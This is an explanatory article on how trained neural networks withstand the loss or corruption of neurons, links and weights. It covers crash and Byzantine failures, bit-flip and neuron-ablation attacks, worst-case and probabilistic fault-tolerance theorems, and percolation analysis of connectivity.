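# Structural attacks on neural networks: what happens when nodes and links fail

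## What it means for part of a trained network to fail

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many small connected units. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections over many examples until the outputs are mostly right, and after that the strengths normally stay fixed. A trained network can fail in two ways. Someone can give it an adversarial input, which is altered slightly to make the output wrong, while the network itself stays unchanged. Or parts of the network can go missing or take on wrong values, for example because a memory cell has worn out or an attacker has tampered with the network. Such loss or corruption of parts is called structural damage, whether it is accidental or deliberate. A structural attack is structural damage that someone chooses in order to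 do harm.

### Neurons, links and layers

The basic unit is the neuron, or node. It receives numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. Each weight belongs to one link between two neurons. Neurons sit in layers, and in the plainest design, the feed-forward network, every layer takes its numbers from the layer before it. For neuron $j$ in layer $l$,

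$$s_j^{(l)}=\sum_i w_{ji}^{(l)}\,y_i^{(l-1)},\qquad y_j^{(l)}=\varphi\big(s_j^{(l)}\big)$$

where $y_i^{(l-1)}$ is the output of neuron $i$ in the previous layer, $w_{ji}^{(l)}$ is the weight of the link between the two, and $\varphi$ is the activation function. A common choice for $\varphi$ is ReLU, which passes positive sums on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Another is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1.

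Large language models use a design called the transformer, which has some larger parts that an experimenter can also remove. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running state for each token, a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. In each layer, attention heads run first. Each head calculates how relevant the other tokens are to the current one and brings over a mixture of their information in those proportions. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately. It expands the running state into a longer list, applies the activation function, and shrinks the result back with a final weight matrix, the down-projection, whose output is added to the running state. A mixture-of-experts model has many feed-forward blocks in parallel, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

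A "node" in a language model may be a neuron, an expert or an entire layer, so it is worth checking which is meant. Even "neuron" can refer to units at different places in the network. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) compares silencing neurons at two places inside the feed-forward blocks of models that handle both images and text. The models generally collapsed after fewer neurons were silenced at the down-projection than at the gate projection, one of the matrices that expand the block's input.

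### Silence, wrong values and flipped bits

In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) treat a neural network like a group of computers that work together but can fail independently, and they borrow two terms from distributed computing. A neuron has a crash failure when it stops sending values, so the neurons after it treat its output as 0. It has a Byzantine failure when it sends an arbitrary value instead. Links can fail in the same two ways. A crashed link has weight 0, and a Byzantine link transmits a value other than the correct one. They also assume a limit on the value a link can carry, because without one a single Byzantine neuron could ruin any network.

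Experimenters who "mask", "ablate" or "knock out" a part are nearly always simulating a crash, though the details vary. In *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017) knock out a node by setting all its incoming weights to zero. This is equivalent to a crash for a ReLU neuron, because ReLU of zero is zero, but a sigmoid neuron would keep sending 0.5.

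*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, 2026) describes stuck-at faults, which are hardware faults that fix a weight permanently at logic low (0) or logic high (1), whatever the input. Manufacturing defects, ageing devices, environmental stress and attackers can all cause them. A weight stuck at zero is the same as a crashed link, while a weight stuck at one is closer to a Byzantine failure.

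A bit flip changes one stored binary digit, and its effect depends heavily on which one. If the weight 0.5 is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the sign bit turns it into −0.5. Flipping the top exponent bit turns it into about $1.7\times10^{38}$, and flipping the next exponent bit shrinks it to about $3\times10^{-20}$, which is in effect a crash. Rakin, He and Fan (2019) considered floating-point networks too easy a target for this reason, so *Bit-Flip Attack* studies quantized networks, which store weights as small whole numbers. In an 8-bit integer the top bit is worth −128, so flipping it turns 5 into −123. That error is large, but no single flip can change the integer by more than 128.

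Network science, which studies systems such as power grids and social networks, has long distinguished between removing parts at random and targeting them. According to the review *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025), random selection models failures and errors, while targeted attacks model interventions by someone with information. Targeting requires a way to rank the parts. In *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026) use the simplest ranking available, the size of each link's weight. They remove links at random, largest first or smallest first. Removing the largest first is a crude attack, while removing the smallest first is what one would do to make the network smaller.

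### The two attacks as formulas

An input attack holds the weights $W$ fixed and looks for a small change $\delta$ to one input $x$. Write $f_W(x)$ for the network's output, $t$ for the correct answer and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; L\big(f_W(x+\delta),\,t\big)$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes an attack as a search for high loss within a set of allowed changes to each data point. Training a network on the inputs found by this search is called adversarial training.

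A structural attack leaves the inputs alone. From the set $N$ of all nodes (or all links) it picks a subset $S$ of at most $k$ to delete, so as to maximise the average loss over all inputs:

$$\max_{S\subseteq N,\;|S|\le k}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\Big[L\big(f_{W\setminus S}(x),\,t\big)\Big]$$

Researchers can't average over every possible input, so they use a sample, often a tiny one. Rakin and colleagues choose which bits to flip using 128 or 256 images. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, rank the neurons of a language model using one passage of 30 tokens. They also reverse the problem by fixing the amount of harm and looking for the smallest set of neurons that causes it.

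Altering a network's input and altering its structure require very different access. To alter an input, an attacker only needs to be able to submit one. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that attackers who see only a model's outputs can often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. A structural attacker has to change numbers inside the running system, so they need write access to the weights or a way to disturb the memory that holds them. They usually also need to know the weights to choose effective changes.

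Another difference is that an adversarial input normally spoils one output, whereas a deleted neuron stays deleted for every user until someone restores it. There are exceptions on both sides. NIST describes universal perturbations, which are single patterns that cause errors when added to most images, and *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) includes an attack that alters stored weights to target a single chosen sample.

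The sizes of the two kinds of attack are also limited in different units, and one limit can't be converted into the other. The limit $\varepsilon$ is in the units of the input, such as pixel brightness, and for images it is usually meant to keep the change too small for a person to see. The limit $k$ is the number of neurons, links or, for Rakin and colleagues, flipped bits. It represents the attacker's effort, since people don't look at weights the way they look at a picture. *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) puts both attacks in one notation by letting every input value change by up to $\varepsilon_x$ and every weight in a layer by up to a similar limit. But that describes a slight change to a great many weights, rather than the total loss of a few.

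The structural search is also harder in one respect, because its choices are discrete. Pixel values vary smoothly, so an input attacker can follow the slope of the loss in small steps; Dangarikar and Merkel take forty per image. A neuron is either in $S$ or out of it, and $n$ neurons have $2^n$ subsets. Qin and colleagues count over 1.1 billion neurons in a model with 72 billion parameters, which gives about $2\times10^{26}$ ways to choose three. Instead of testing every combination, they rank neurons by how much their outputs shift when noise enters the input, then silence them from the top of the list until the model breaks. This kind of shortcut can find a very harmful set, but failing to find one doesn't show that the network has no weak spot.

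### A network of three neurons

Take two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and let

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),\quad y=h_1-h_2+h_3$$

The answer is "yes" if $y$ exceeds 0.5 and "no" otherwise. For the input (1, 1), the neurons give 2, 1 and 1, so $y=2$ and the answer is "yes". The $x_1$ terms always cancel, leaving $y=2x_2$, so the network only checks whether $x_2$ is above 0.25.

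An input attacker starting from (1, 1) therefore has to drag $x_2$ down to 0.25, three quarters of its whole range. Changing $x_1$ does nothing. A structural attacker who deletes the link from $x_1$ to $h_1$ brings $y$ down to 1, and the answer stands. Deleting the neuron $h_1$ gives $y=0-1+1=0$, and the answer flips. If all inputs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the effect of each deletion on the rest of them is easy to work out:

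| Deleted | What $y$ becomes | $y$ at (1, 1) | Inputs whose answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | $2x_2$ | 2 | 0% |
| link $x_1\to h_1$ | $2x_2-x_1$ | 1 | 25% |
| neuron $h_1$ | $x_2-x_1$ | 0 | 62.5% |
| neuron $h_2$ | $x_1+2x_2$ | 3 | 18.75% |
| neuron $h_3$ | $x_2$ | 1 | 25% |

Losing one neuron at random changes about 35% of answers on average. An attacker who knows the network would remove $h_1$, which changes 62.5%. If $h_1$ is instead Byzantine and sends −10 whatever the input, the network always answers "no", which changes 75% of its answers.

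Every link here has a weight of size 1, so ranking links by weight would not have singled out $h_1$. The damage from deleting several parts also isn't the sum of the damage from deleting each one. Deleting $h_2$ after $h_1$ lowers the share of changed answers from 62.5% to 25%, because once $h_1$ was gone, nothing added the $x_1$ that $h_2$ subtracted. The $k$ parts that score highest separately may therefore not be the most damaging set.

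### Accuracy, perplexity and the damage curve

The usual measure for classifiers is accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network gets right. Some studies, including the one by Cheney and colleagues, use the more lenient top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right label is among the network's five strongest outputs. Their undamaged network, AlexNet, scores 0.791. Guessing five of the 1,000 labels would score 0.005, and the network falls to that level once a layer has lost all its incoming links. Any such score has to be compared with chance, because 25% is a complete failure on a four-choice test but far above chance on AlexNet's.

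Language models predict text, and there the usual measure is perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log P(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

where $P(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Lower is better, and there is no upper limit. Qin and colleagues call a set of neurons critical when silencing it multiplies perplexity by at least ten.

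Accuracy can badly understate damage that is obvious from perplexity. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set a few individual weights of the language model OLMo-7B to zero. Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a four-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The test counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, and the ranking of the options can survive even when the model no longer writes coherent text.

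A damage curve plots performance against the fraction of parts removed. If it slopes down gently, engineers speak of graceful degradation; a cliff means that some small further loss causes collapse. To compare curves, network scientists often boil each one down to the area beneath it. *HWL-HIN* (2025) gives the formula as

$$R=\int_0^1 s(\rho)\,d\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction of nodes removed and $s$ is the share of the network still in the largest connected piece. For a neural network one has to put accuracy in place of $s$, because connection is a poor guide to function. With $h_1$ gone, both inputs of the little network above still reach the output, and most of the answers are wrong anyway.

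The order of removal can change the curve greatly. If the three neurons are removed in the order $h_1$, $h_3$, $h_2$, the share of unchanged answers goes from 100% to 37.5%, 25% and 25%. In the order $h_2$, $h_3$, $h_1$, it goes from 100% to 81.25%, 81.25% and 25%. Joining the points with straight lines gives areas under the curve of 0.42 and 0.75 for the same network. Random removal needs many repeats for a similar reason. When Dangarikar and Merkel zeroed 40% of the weights in a small digit classifier, the average accuracy over five runs was 70%, with a standard deviation of 31 points. A curve measured at every tenth of the network will also miss the point of collapse if removing a handful of neurons causes it.

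### Other things that go by the same names

A graph neural network takes a graph as its input, for example a set of documents and the links between them. Attacks that change the edges of this graph are input attacks in the terms used above, because they leave the network's weights as they were. The edges are part of the input, as pixels are in an image. In *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021) use "structural perturbation" to mean that an attacker adds or deletes edges in the input graph. They measure its size by the number of node pairs affected, which resembles $k$ but counts changes to the input. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) describes random and targeted edge deletion, also in the input graph.

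Pruning is more like failure, since it actually deletes parts of the trained network. Engineers prune to save memory and computing time, so they usually delete the parts they expect to matter least and then retrain the network to help it recover. Dangarikar and Merkel, for example, set the smallest weights to zero and retrain. According to *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), practitioners typically also train language models further after pruning to restore lost abilities, but the pruned models may still get stuck repeating words and phrases. A fault that occurs while a network is in use allows no such repair. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui exclude retraining from their definition of robustness because applications like flight control cannot stop for it.

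A network that has been pruned and retrained can be far more accurate than one that has lost the same share of its weights to faults. Dangarikar and Merkel's digit classifier was 98.3% accurate after they pruned 80% of its weights and retrained it. When simulated faults set 80% of the unpruned version's weights to zero, accuracy fell to 11.8%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The two cases differ in both the choice of weights and the retraining, so the gap does not show how much each contributes. Experiments described as pruning can also be tests of structural damage. Sulyok and colleagues, for example, call all their link removals pruning but never retrain the network.

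Dropout is a training method that temporarily disables randomly chosen neurons or links at each step, so the network learns not to depend on any one of them. All of them are active in the finished network. Cheney and colleagues attribute the robustness of the two AlexNet layers trained with dropout to this method. In effect, it trains the network for random crash failures. It is less clear whether dropout helps against an attacker, since random draws from a large network will rarely select the most damaging set.

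## Mathematical limits on how much failure a network can absorb

A theorem can cover every choice of failed neurons and every input, provided that the network meets its assumptions, while experiments that remove parts of a network cover only the cases tested. In 2017, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui proved theorems of this kind about how many neurons can fail, without retraining, before the output becomes unacceptably wrong.

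### Spare accuracy and the one-layer theorem

The network has to approximate a target function $F$, whose inputs and outputs all lie between 0 and 1. Its output is a weighted sum of the neurons in its last layer. Each neuron uses an activation function, such as the sigmoid, whose values stay between 0 and 1. The network tolerates $n$ failures if its error on every input stays within $\epsilon$, the largest error the user will accept, whichever $n$ neurons fail.

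The smallest network that achieves an error of $\epsilon$ can't lose a single neuron without exceeding that error, because a neuron it could lose would not have been needed. But engineers rarely build the smallest possible network. They have only examples of the target function, so they can't work out the minimum size, and they normally use more neurons than necessary, which is called over-provisioning. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui measure over-provisioning by spare accuracy instead of by counting spare neurons. If the intact network has an error of at most $\epsilon'$, which is smaller than $\epsilon$, failures can add as much as $\epsilon - \epsilon'$ to the error without pushing it above $\epsilon$.

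For a network with one layer of neurons, they prove that it tolerates $N_{\text{fail}}$ crashes whenever

$$N_{\text{fail}}\le\frac{\epsilon-\epsilon'}{w_m}$$

where $w_m$ is the size of the largest weight between a neuron and the output. The proof is short. When neuron $i$ crashes, the output loses the term $w_i y_i$. Since $y_i$ is at most 1, this term is no larger than $w_m$, and $n$ crashes shift the output by at most $n\,w_m$. The intact network was already wrong by up to $\epsilon'$, so the total error is at most $\epsilon'+n\,w_m$.

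Suppose the user accepts an error of 0.10, the intact network has an error of 0.02, and the largest weight is 0.01. Then the network tolerates (0.10 − 0.02)/0.01 = 8 crashes. With nine crashes, the error could reach 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.11.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also show that the bound is tight, with a case where one more crash breaks the limit. The crashed neurons all have the largest weight, with the same sign. The input drives all of them close to their maximum output of 1, and the intact network's output for that input is already wrong by almost $\epsilon'$ in the same direction. An attacker would look for such a case. However, the bound is tight only in the sense that no formula using $\epsilon$, $\epsilon'$ and $w_m$ alone can do better, and a particular network may tolerate far more crashes. If one neuron has a weight of 0.01 and all the others have 0.001, the same proof with the actual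 weights allows 71 crashes, while the formula gives 8.

The number of neurons doesn't appear in the formula, but it limits how small the weights can be. If the target function reaches 1 for some input, the intact network has to reach at least 0.98 there, which takes at least 98 neurons with weights of 0.01. Eight crashes are therefore at most about 8% of the layer. Duplicating every neuron and halving the outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged and doubles the tolerated crashes to 16, but it also doubles the layer's size, so the guaranteed share stays the same.

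### One neuron with unlimited output

Byzantine failures, in which a neuron sends a wrong value, are much worse than failures in which it goes silent. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that if there is no limit on the values neurons can send, no network tolerates even one Byzantine neuron. For example, a last-layer neuron with a weight of 0.01 can move the output by 10 by sending 1,000, even though all correct answers lie between 0 and 1. Extra neurons don't help, since the faulty one can always send a larger number.

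This is the reason for their limit on what a link can transmit, which they call $C$ and justify by the limited capacity of biological synapses. In the one-layer theorem, $w_m$ then becomes $C\,w_m$. With the numbers above, a limit of 2 allows four Byzantine neurons and a limit of 10 allows none. (It is safest to read $C$ as the largest possible *error*. A neuron that should send 1 and sends −2 instead is off by 3.)

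In a digital computer, the limit depends on how the machine stores numbers. Floating-point numbers are effectively unlimited, since a single bit flip can produce a value of about $10^{38}$, while small whole numbers impose a real limit. The activation function also matters. A ReLU neuron has no maximum output, so even a crash can remove an arbitrarily large term from the sum, and the theorem applies only if one knows how large the neuron's output can get.

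### Why the bound loosens with width and depth

In a deeper network, an error from an early layer reaches the output through neurons that are themselves working correctly. Suppose that $f_l$ of the $N_l$ neurons in layer $l$ fail, each with an error of at most $C$. A healthy neuron in the next layer multiplies each of these errors by a weight and adds them up. Its activation function then multiplies the total by at most $K$, the steepest slope of the curve, which is 1/4 for the standard sigmoid. Every healthy neuron in that layer passes its own error on, and the process repeats until the output. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui add up the contributions from all $L$ layers and call the result the forward error propagation:

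$$\mathrm{Fep}=C\,w_m^{(L+1)}\sum_{l=1}^{L} f_l\prod_{j=l+1}^{L}K\,w_m^{(j)}\,(N_j-f_j)$$

Here $w_m^{(j)}$ is the largest weight on the links into layer $j$, and layer $L+1$ is the output. For crashes, $C$ is 1. The network tolerates the failures if Fep stays below $\epsilon-\epsilon'$. The formula is attractive because it uses only the weights and the layer sizes, with no search through combinations of failed neurons.

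Each layer between the fault and the output multiplies the bound by roughly $K N w_m$. The table gives the bound for a single crash in a sigmoid network whose largest weight is 0.01 in every layer:

| Where the neuron crashes | 1,000 neurons per layer | 4,000 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| last layer | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| one layer earlier | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| two layers earlier | 0.063 | 1 |
| nine layers earlier | 38 | 10,000,000 |

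With spare accuracy of 0.08, the narrower network is guaranteed to survive the crash of one neuron if that neuron is in any of the last three layers, but not if it is in an earlier layer.

Most of this growth comes from the method of proof. Each of the 1,000 last-layer neurons sends a value between 0 and 1 with a weight of at most 0.01, so errors in earlier layers can shift the output by at most 10, and the bound of 38 cannot be reached. The calculation assumes that every link has the largest weight in its layer, every sigmoid is at its steepest point, and all the errors have the same sign. In a trained network, weights vary in size and sign, and many errors cancel. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also call the many-layer bound tight, but a real sigmoid network can approach it only while the errors are small enough for the sigmoid to be approximately linear.

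Width is harmful in the table only because the weights stay the same. If an engineer makes $r$ copies of every neuron and divides the outgoing weights by $r$, the product $N w_m$ doesn't change and the final weight shrinks, so the bound falls by a factor of $r$. In principle, one can build a network to withstand any given number of failures, though it may need to be very large.

The same method covers links. An error on a link changes the sum inside the receiving neuron, and the activation function multiplies that change by at most $K$. Cutting a link with a weight of 0.01 in a sigmoid network therefore changes the receiving neuron's output by at most 0.0025. If the receiving neuron itself crashes, its output can change by 1, which is 400 times that limit.

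In some kinds of network, errors don't have to grow with depth. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) studies networks of threshold units, which add up whole numbers and switch on or off depending on the total. Each unit exists in $r$ copies, and every unit reads all the copies of its inputs. As long as fewer than $r/2$ of the values it reads are wrong, the unit computes the right answer, so it doesn't pass the error on. The copies also protect against random noise in the units' sums, and the number needed grows very slowly with the number of steps the network runs. But these networks are designed by hand for a known computation. Trained networks lack the gap between right and wrong totals that makes this correction possible, and their units pass small errors along.

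### Random crashes

An engineer worried about ageing hardware may need only a probabilistic guarantee, rather than one that covers the worst possible set of failures. In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) assume that each neuron crashes independently with a small probability $p$. They seek a guarantee that the added loss will reach $\epsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$.

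El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that even estimating the average error to within a fixed margin is NP-hard for networks in general, so the computing time is likely to grow very rapidly with network size. They therefore assume that crashes are rare, with $p$ no higher than about one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and that each layer has at least about 100 neurons. Their third assumption is more demanding. As the layers get wider, neighbouring neurons must compute similar things, so that the network approaches a smooth, continuous version of itself. The output must also respond smoothly to the loss of a neuron, and they point out that their approximation fails for ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero.

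Under these assumptions, the change in output $\Delta$ caused by crashes in one layer has approximately this mean and variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta\approx p\sum_i\frac{\partial y}{\partial \xi_i},\qquad \mathrm{Var}\,\Delta\approx p\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial \xi_i}\Big)^2$$

The variable $\xi_i$ is 0 when neuron $i$ is intact and 1 when it has crashed, so each derivative measures how fast the output changes as that neuron's signal begins to weaken. In a smooth network with $n$ neurons in the layer, each derivative is about $1/n$ in size, so the mean stays the same as the layer widens, while the variance falls in proportion to $1/n$.

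El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate this with two extreme networks, whose inputs all equal 1. The output of the first is the average of $n$ neurons, while the output of the second depends on only one of its neurons. With $n=1{,}000$ and $p=0.001$, the average drop in output is 0.001 for both, but the standard deviation is 0.001 for the first and 0.032 for the second. The first network usually loses at most two thousandths of its output, while the second loses all of its output one time in a thousand and otherwise loses nothing.

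Chebyshev's inequality turns the mean and variance into a guarantee by limiting the probability that a random quantity falls far from its mean. For the averaging network, it shows that the chance of a drop of 0.01 or more is at most 1.2%. The true chance is about one in ten million, so the bound is still very conservative. For the network that relies on one neuron, the bound is above 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

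The formulas also suggest why ordinary training provides some protection. Training stops near a point where small changes to the weights no longer improve the average loss. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that the average effect of rare random crashes is also close to zero at such a point. Because this is an average over inputs and crashes, a few combinations could still be very damaging. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also find that balancing the layers is best when the total number of neurons is fixed, because a very narrow layer becomes a single point of failure.

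Their experiments are mostly small. They trained sigmoid networks with about 100 neurons on handwritten digits, using ten different dropout strengths, then let each first-layer neuron crash with a probability of 5%. The variance formula ranked pairs of networks by dropout strength and got only 3.6% of them wrong. A bound that multiplies the norms of the weight matrices, which resembles the worst-case formula, got 25% to 32% wrong. The new formula for the mean got 41% wrong, only slightly better than chance. Encouragingly, the variance formula worked at a crash rate at least 50 times the one the theory assumes. They also report that their formulas predict the magnitude of the error in VGG16, a much larger image classifier.

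They also used the variance formula as an extra training penalty and combined it with duplication, which means running several copies of the network and taking the median answer. Once the chance of a bad result is below one third, duplication reduces that chance exponentially as copies are added. Their procedure called for 20 copies of a digit classifier with 500 neurons in its first layer to guarantee that the added loss would exceed 0.009 no more than once in 100,000 times.

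All of this assumes that crashes are independent. A fault that disables a whole block of memory violates that assumption, and so does an attacker. In the network that relies on a single neuron, a random crash has a one in 1,000 chance of hitting that neuron, but an attacker who can read the weights will find it immediately.

### Small changes to every weight

A classifier's answer stays correct as long as the right class keeps the highest score, even if its exact output changes. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) therefore studies the margin, the difference between the scores of two classes. Every weight in layer $N$ may change by up to $\varepsilon_N$, in whichever direction reduces the margin most. If the largest possible reduction is smaller than the margin, the answer can't change.

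Their network is feed-forward with $L$ weight matrices, and the activation function must be non-negative, never decrease and have a slope of at most 1. ReLU qualifies. When only layer $N$ changes, and it is not the last, the margin between classes $i$ and $j$ moves by at most

$$\varepsilon_N\;\big\|W^{L}_{i}-W^{L}_{j}\big\|_1\;\big\|z^{N-1}\big\|_1\prod_{m=N+1}^{L-1} R_m$$

where $\|z^{N-1}\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values entering the altered layer, and $R_m$ is the largest total of absolute weights into any one neuron of layer $m$. The second factor measures how differently the two classes weigh the last hidden layer. For changes in the last layer alone, the bound is simply $2\varepsilon_L\|z^{L-1}\|_1$. When several layers change, the bounds add up, but each has to use the larger values that altered earlier layers might send.

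This bound improves on the 2017 formula by using the values that a particular input produces in the network, so an input that activates few neurons gets a smaller bound. But it still includes the product over later layers. If each neuron has 1,000 incoming weights with an average size of 0.01, every $R_m$ is at least 10, and the bound grows at least tenfold with each further layer. Tsai and colleagues conclude that only small perturbations are practical, because the errors grow rapidly as they pass through the layers.

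Deleting a link is a special case in which one weight changes by its full size. The bound is very loose for this case, and the theorem is more useful for rounding errors. If the last hidden layer has 1,000 neurons that each output 0.05, cutting one link with a weight of 0.3 moves the margin by 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. To cover that deletion, $\varepsilon_L$ has to be 0.3, which also allows every other weight in the layer to change by up to 0.3. The bound is then 2 × 0.3 × 50 = 30, which is 2,000 times the actual change.

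Guarantees that must hold for every input are hard to derive without multiplying together a factor for each layer. A common bound uses the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If each norm is 2, the product over thirty layers is about a billion. *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies* (2025) still uses this product to bound how much pruning can change a neural controller's output.

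### When a network falls apart

Percolation theory studies whether any route through a network remains. It began as a model of fluid seeping through a porous material. In network science, researchers remove nodes or links and track the size of the largest connected cluster. The cluster often shrinks gradually and then, at some critical fraction of removals, breaks into small pieces. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* describes percolation as the most studied framework for taking networks apart.

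Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, derived the critical fraction in 2000 for networks with randomly placed links. A large cluster holds together if a node that one reaches along a link has, on average, at least one other link to leave by. Let $k$ be a node's number of links and $\kappa=\langle k^2\rangle/\langle k\rangle$, where the angle brackets mean an average over all nodes of the intact network. Then the network disintegrates once the fraction of nodes lost at random exceeds

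$$p_c=1-\frac{1}{\kappa-1}$$

If links are scattered evenly, with an average of four per node, $\kappa$ is 5 and the network falls apart when 75% of the nodes are gone. Many real networks are much less even. On the Internet, most nodes have few links and a few hubs have many, which makes $\langle k^2\rangle$ very large. Cohen and colleagues calculated that more than 99% of the Internet's nodes would have to fail at random before it disintegrated. According to *Evolution of networks*, the critical fraction in randomly connected networks is the same for random loss of links as for random loss of nodes.

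A network with highly connected hubs tolerates random failures well but is easy to break by attacking the hubs. Albert, Jeong and Barabási simulated both kinds of damage in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, using a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, each a separately run network. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random had no effect on the average distance between the rest. Removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled that distance, and at about 3% the network broke into fragments. A sample of the World Wide Web broke apart after losing the best-connected 6.7% of its pages. For networks of interacting species, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* gives critical fractions of about 0.95 for random loss and 0.2 for targeted loss.

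*Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, a follow-up by Cohen, Erez and colleagues, explains why so few removals are enough. With the Internet's distribution of links, removing the best-connected fraction $p$ of the nodes cuts about $p^{1/3}$ of the remaining nodes' links. Removing the top 3% therefore cuts about 31% of those links, while removing 3% at random would cut only 3%.

These figures should not be applied to neural networks. Every neuron in a fully connected layer has the same number of links, so none is a hub by link count, and Albert and colleagues found that targeted attacks do little more damage than random failures in evenly connected networks. But neurons with the same number of links can have very different weights, and an attacker can rank them by weight or by their effect on the output, which a link count doesn't capture.

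### Paths from input to output

Unlike the Internet's links, those in a neural network also run in one direction, layer by layer. Devlin and Sanders (2025) adapted percolation to this structure in *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective*. They studied dropout during training, but the same calculation applies to a finished network that loses parts at random.

Take $L$ hidden layers with $W$ neurons each and remove every hidden neuron independently with probability $p$. Because each neuron has links to the whole next layer, a path from input to output exists unless some layer has lost all its neurons. The probability that a path survives is therefore

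$$\theta=(1-p^{W})^{L}$$

For a network 10 neurons wide and 100 layers deep, the probability $\theta$ that every layer keeps at least one neuron is 91% when half the neurons are missing and about one in 86,000 when 80% are missing. With 1,000 neurons per layer, a break is practically impossible at either level, since the probability of losing an entire layer is around $10^{-97}$ even when 80% are missing. Devlin and Sanders prove that the risk is confined to networks whose width $W$ grows no faster than the logarithm of their depth. For missing links, the limit is the square root of that logarithm, because separating two layers requires removing about $W^2$ links.

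When no path from input to output survives, the network's output is the same for every input. Devlin and Sanders show that this can stall training in a very deep, narrow network without biases (constants that neurons add to their sums). Most dropout steps leave no path and provide no training signal, so the weights hardly move from their starting values. They extend the argument only informally to networks with biases, and they caution that they haven't shown that practical networks are ever deep and narrow enough for this to happen.

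Sparse networks, which have only a small share of the possible links, come closer to disconnection. One example is a network with 784 inputs (the pixels of a small image) and three layers of 1,000 neurons, in which a random 1% of the possible links exist. Deleting 80% of these links at random leaves 0.2% of the possible links. A first-layer neuron is cut off from the input if all 784 of its possible links are absent, which has probability $0.998^{784}\approx 0.208$. About 79.2% of the first layer, or 792 neurons, can still receive a signal. A second-layer neuron needs a link to at least one of these 792, which has probability $1-0.998^{792}\approx 79.5\%$. The same calculation gives 79.6% for the third layer. These calculations use Devlin and Sanders's layer-by-layer method for missing links, applied to the average number of connected neurons.

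| Links deleted | Layer 1 still reached | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 50% | 98.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 80% | 79.2% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| 90% | 54.4% | 41.9% | 34.3% |
| 95% | 32.4% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

At 80%, the share hardly changes from layer to layer, so adding layers would make little difference. The turning point is at 90%, where a neuron in the second or third layer has one remaining link on average. Beyond 90%, the share falls with each layer, and in a deep enough network no path from the input to the output would remain. The calculation assumes that both the original links and the deletions are random. The numbers would change if training concentrated links on a few neurons, or if an attacker cut the links of the best-connected neurons first.

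### A connected network can still give wrong answers

The third row of the table makes the damage look milder than it is. Four fifths of the last layer can still be reached from the input after four fifths of the links are gone, but a neuron counts as reached even if it has only one path left. Before the damage, an average last-layer neuron had about 784 paths from the input. Each path consists of three links and survives with a probability of $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, so about six are left. The neuron's incoming links have also dropped from ten to two on average, so most of the terms in its sum are missing, and the rest come from neurons that have lost most of their inputs too.

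*Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks* (Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) treats a network as robust when a chosen property changes little under a chosen set of disturbances. It attributes many contradictory findings about "robust" networks to studies that chose different properties. Percolation theory measures whether a network stays connected, which does not show whether a neural network still gives the right answers. Dangarikar and Merkel's unpruned digit classifier did little better than guessing after it lost 80% of its weights, although the remaining 20% is normally far more than an unpruned network needs to stay connected.

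A network with no path from its input to its output has failed, because its output can't respond to the input. But a surviving path doesn't prove that the network still works, because percolation treats all links as equal. A path through three weights of 0.001 counts as much as one through three weights of 1, although in a ReLU network with no other active links, the first would pass on a billionth of the signal and the second all of it.

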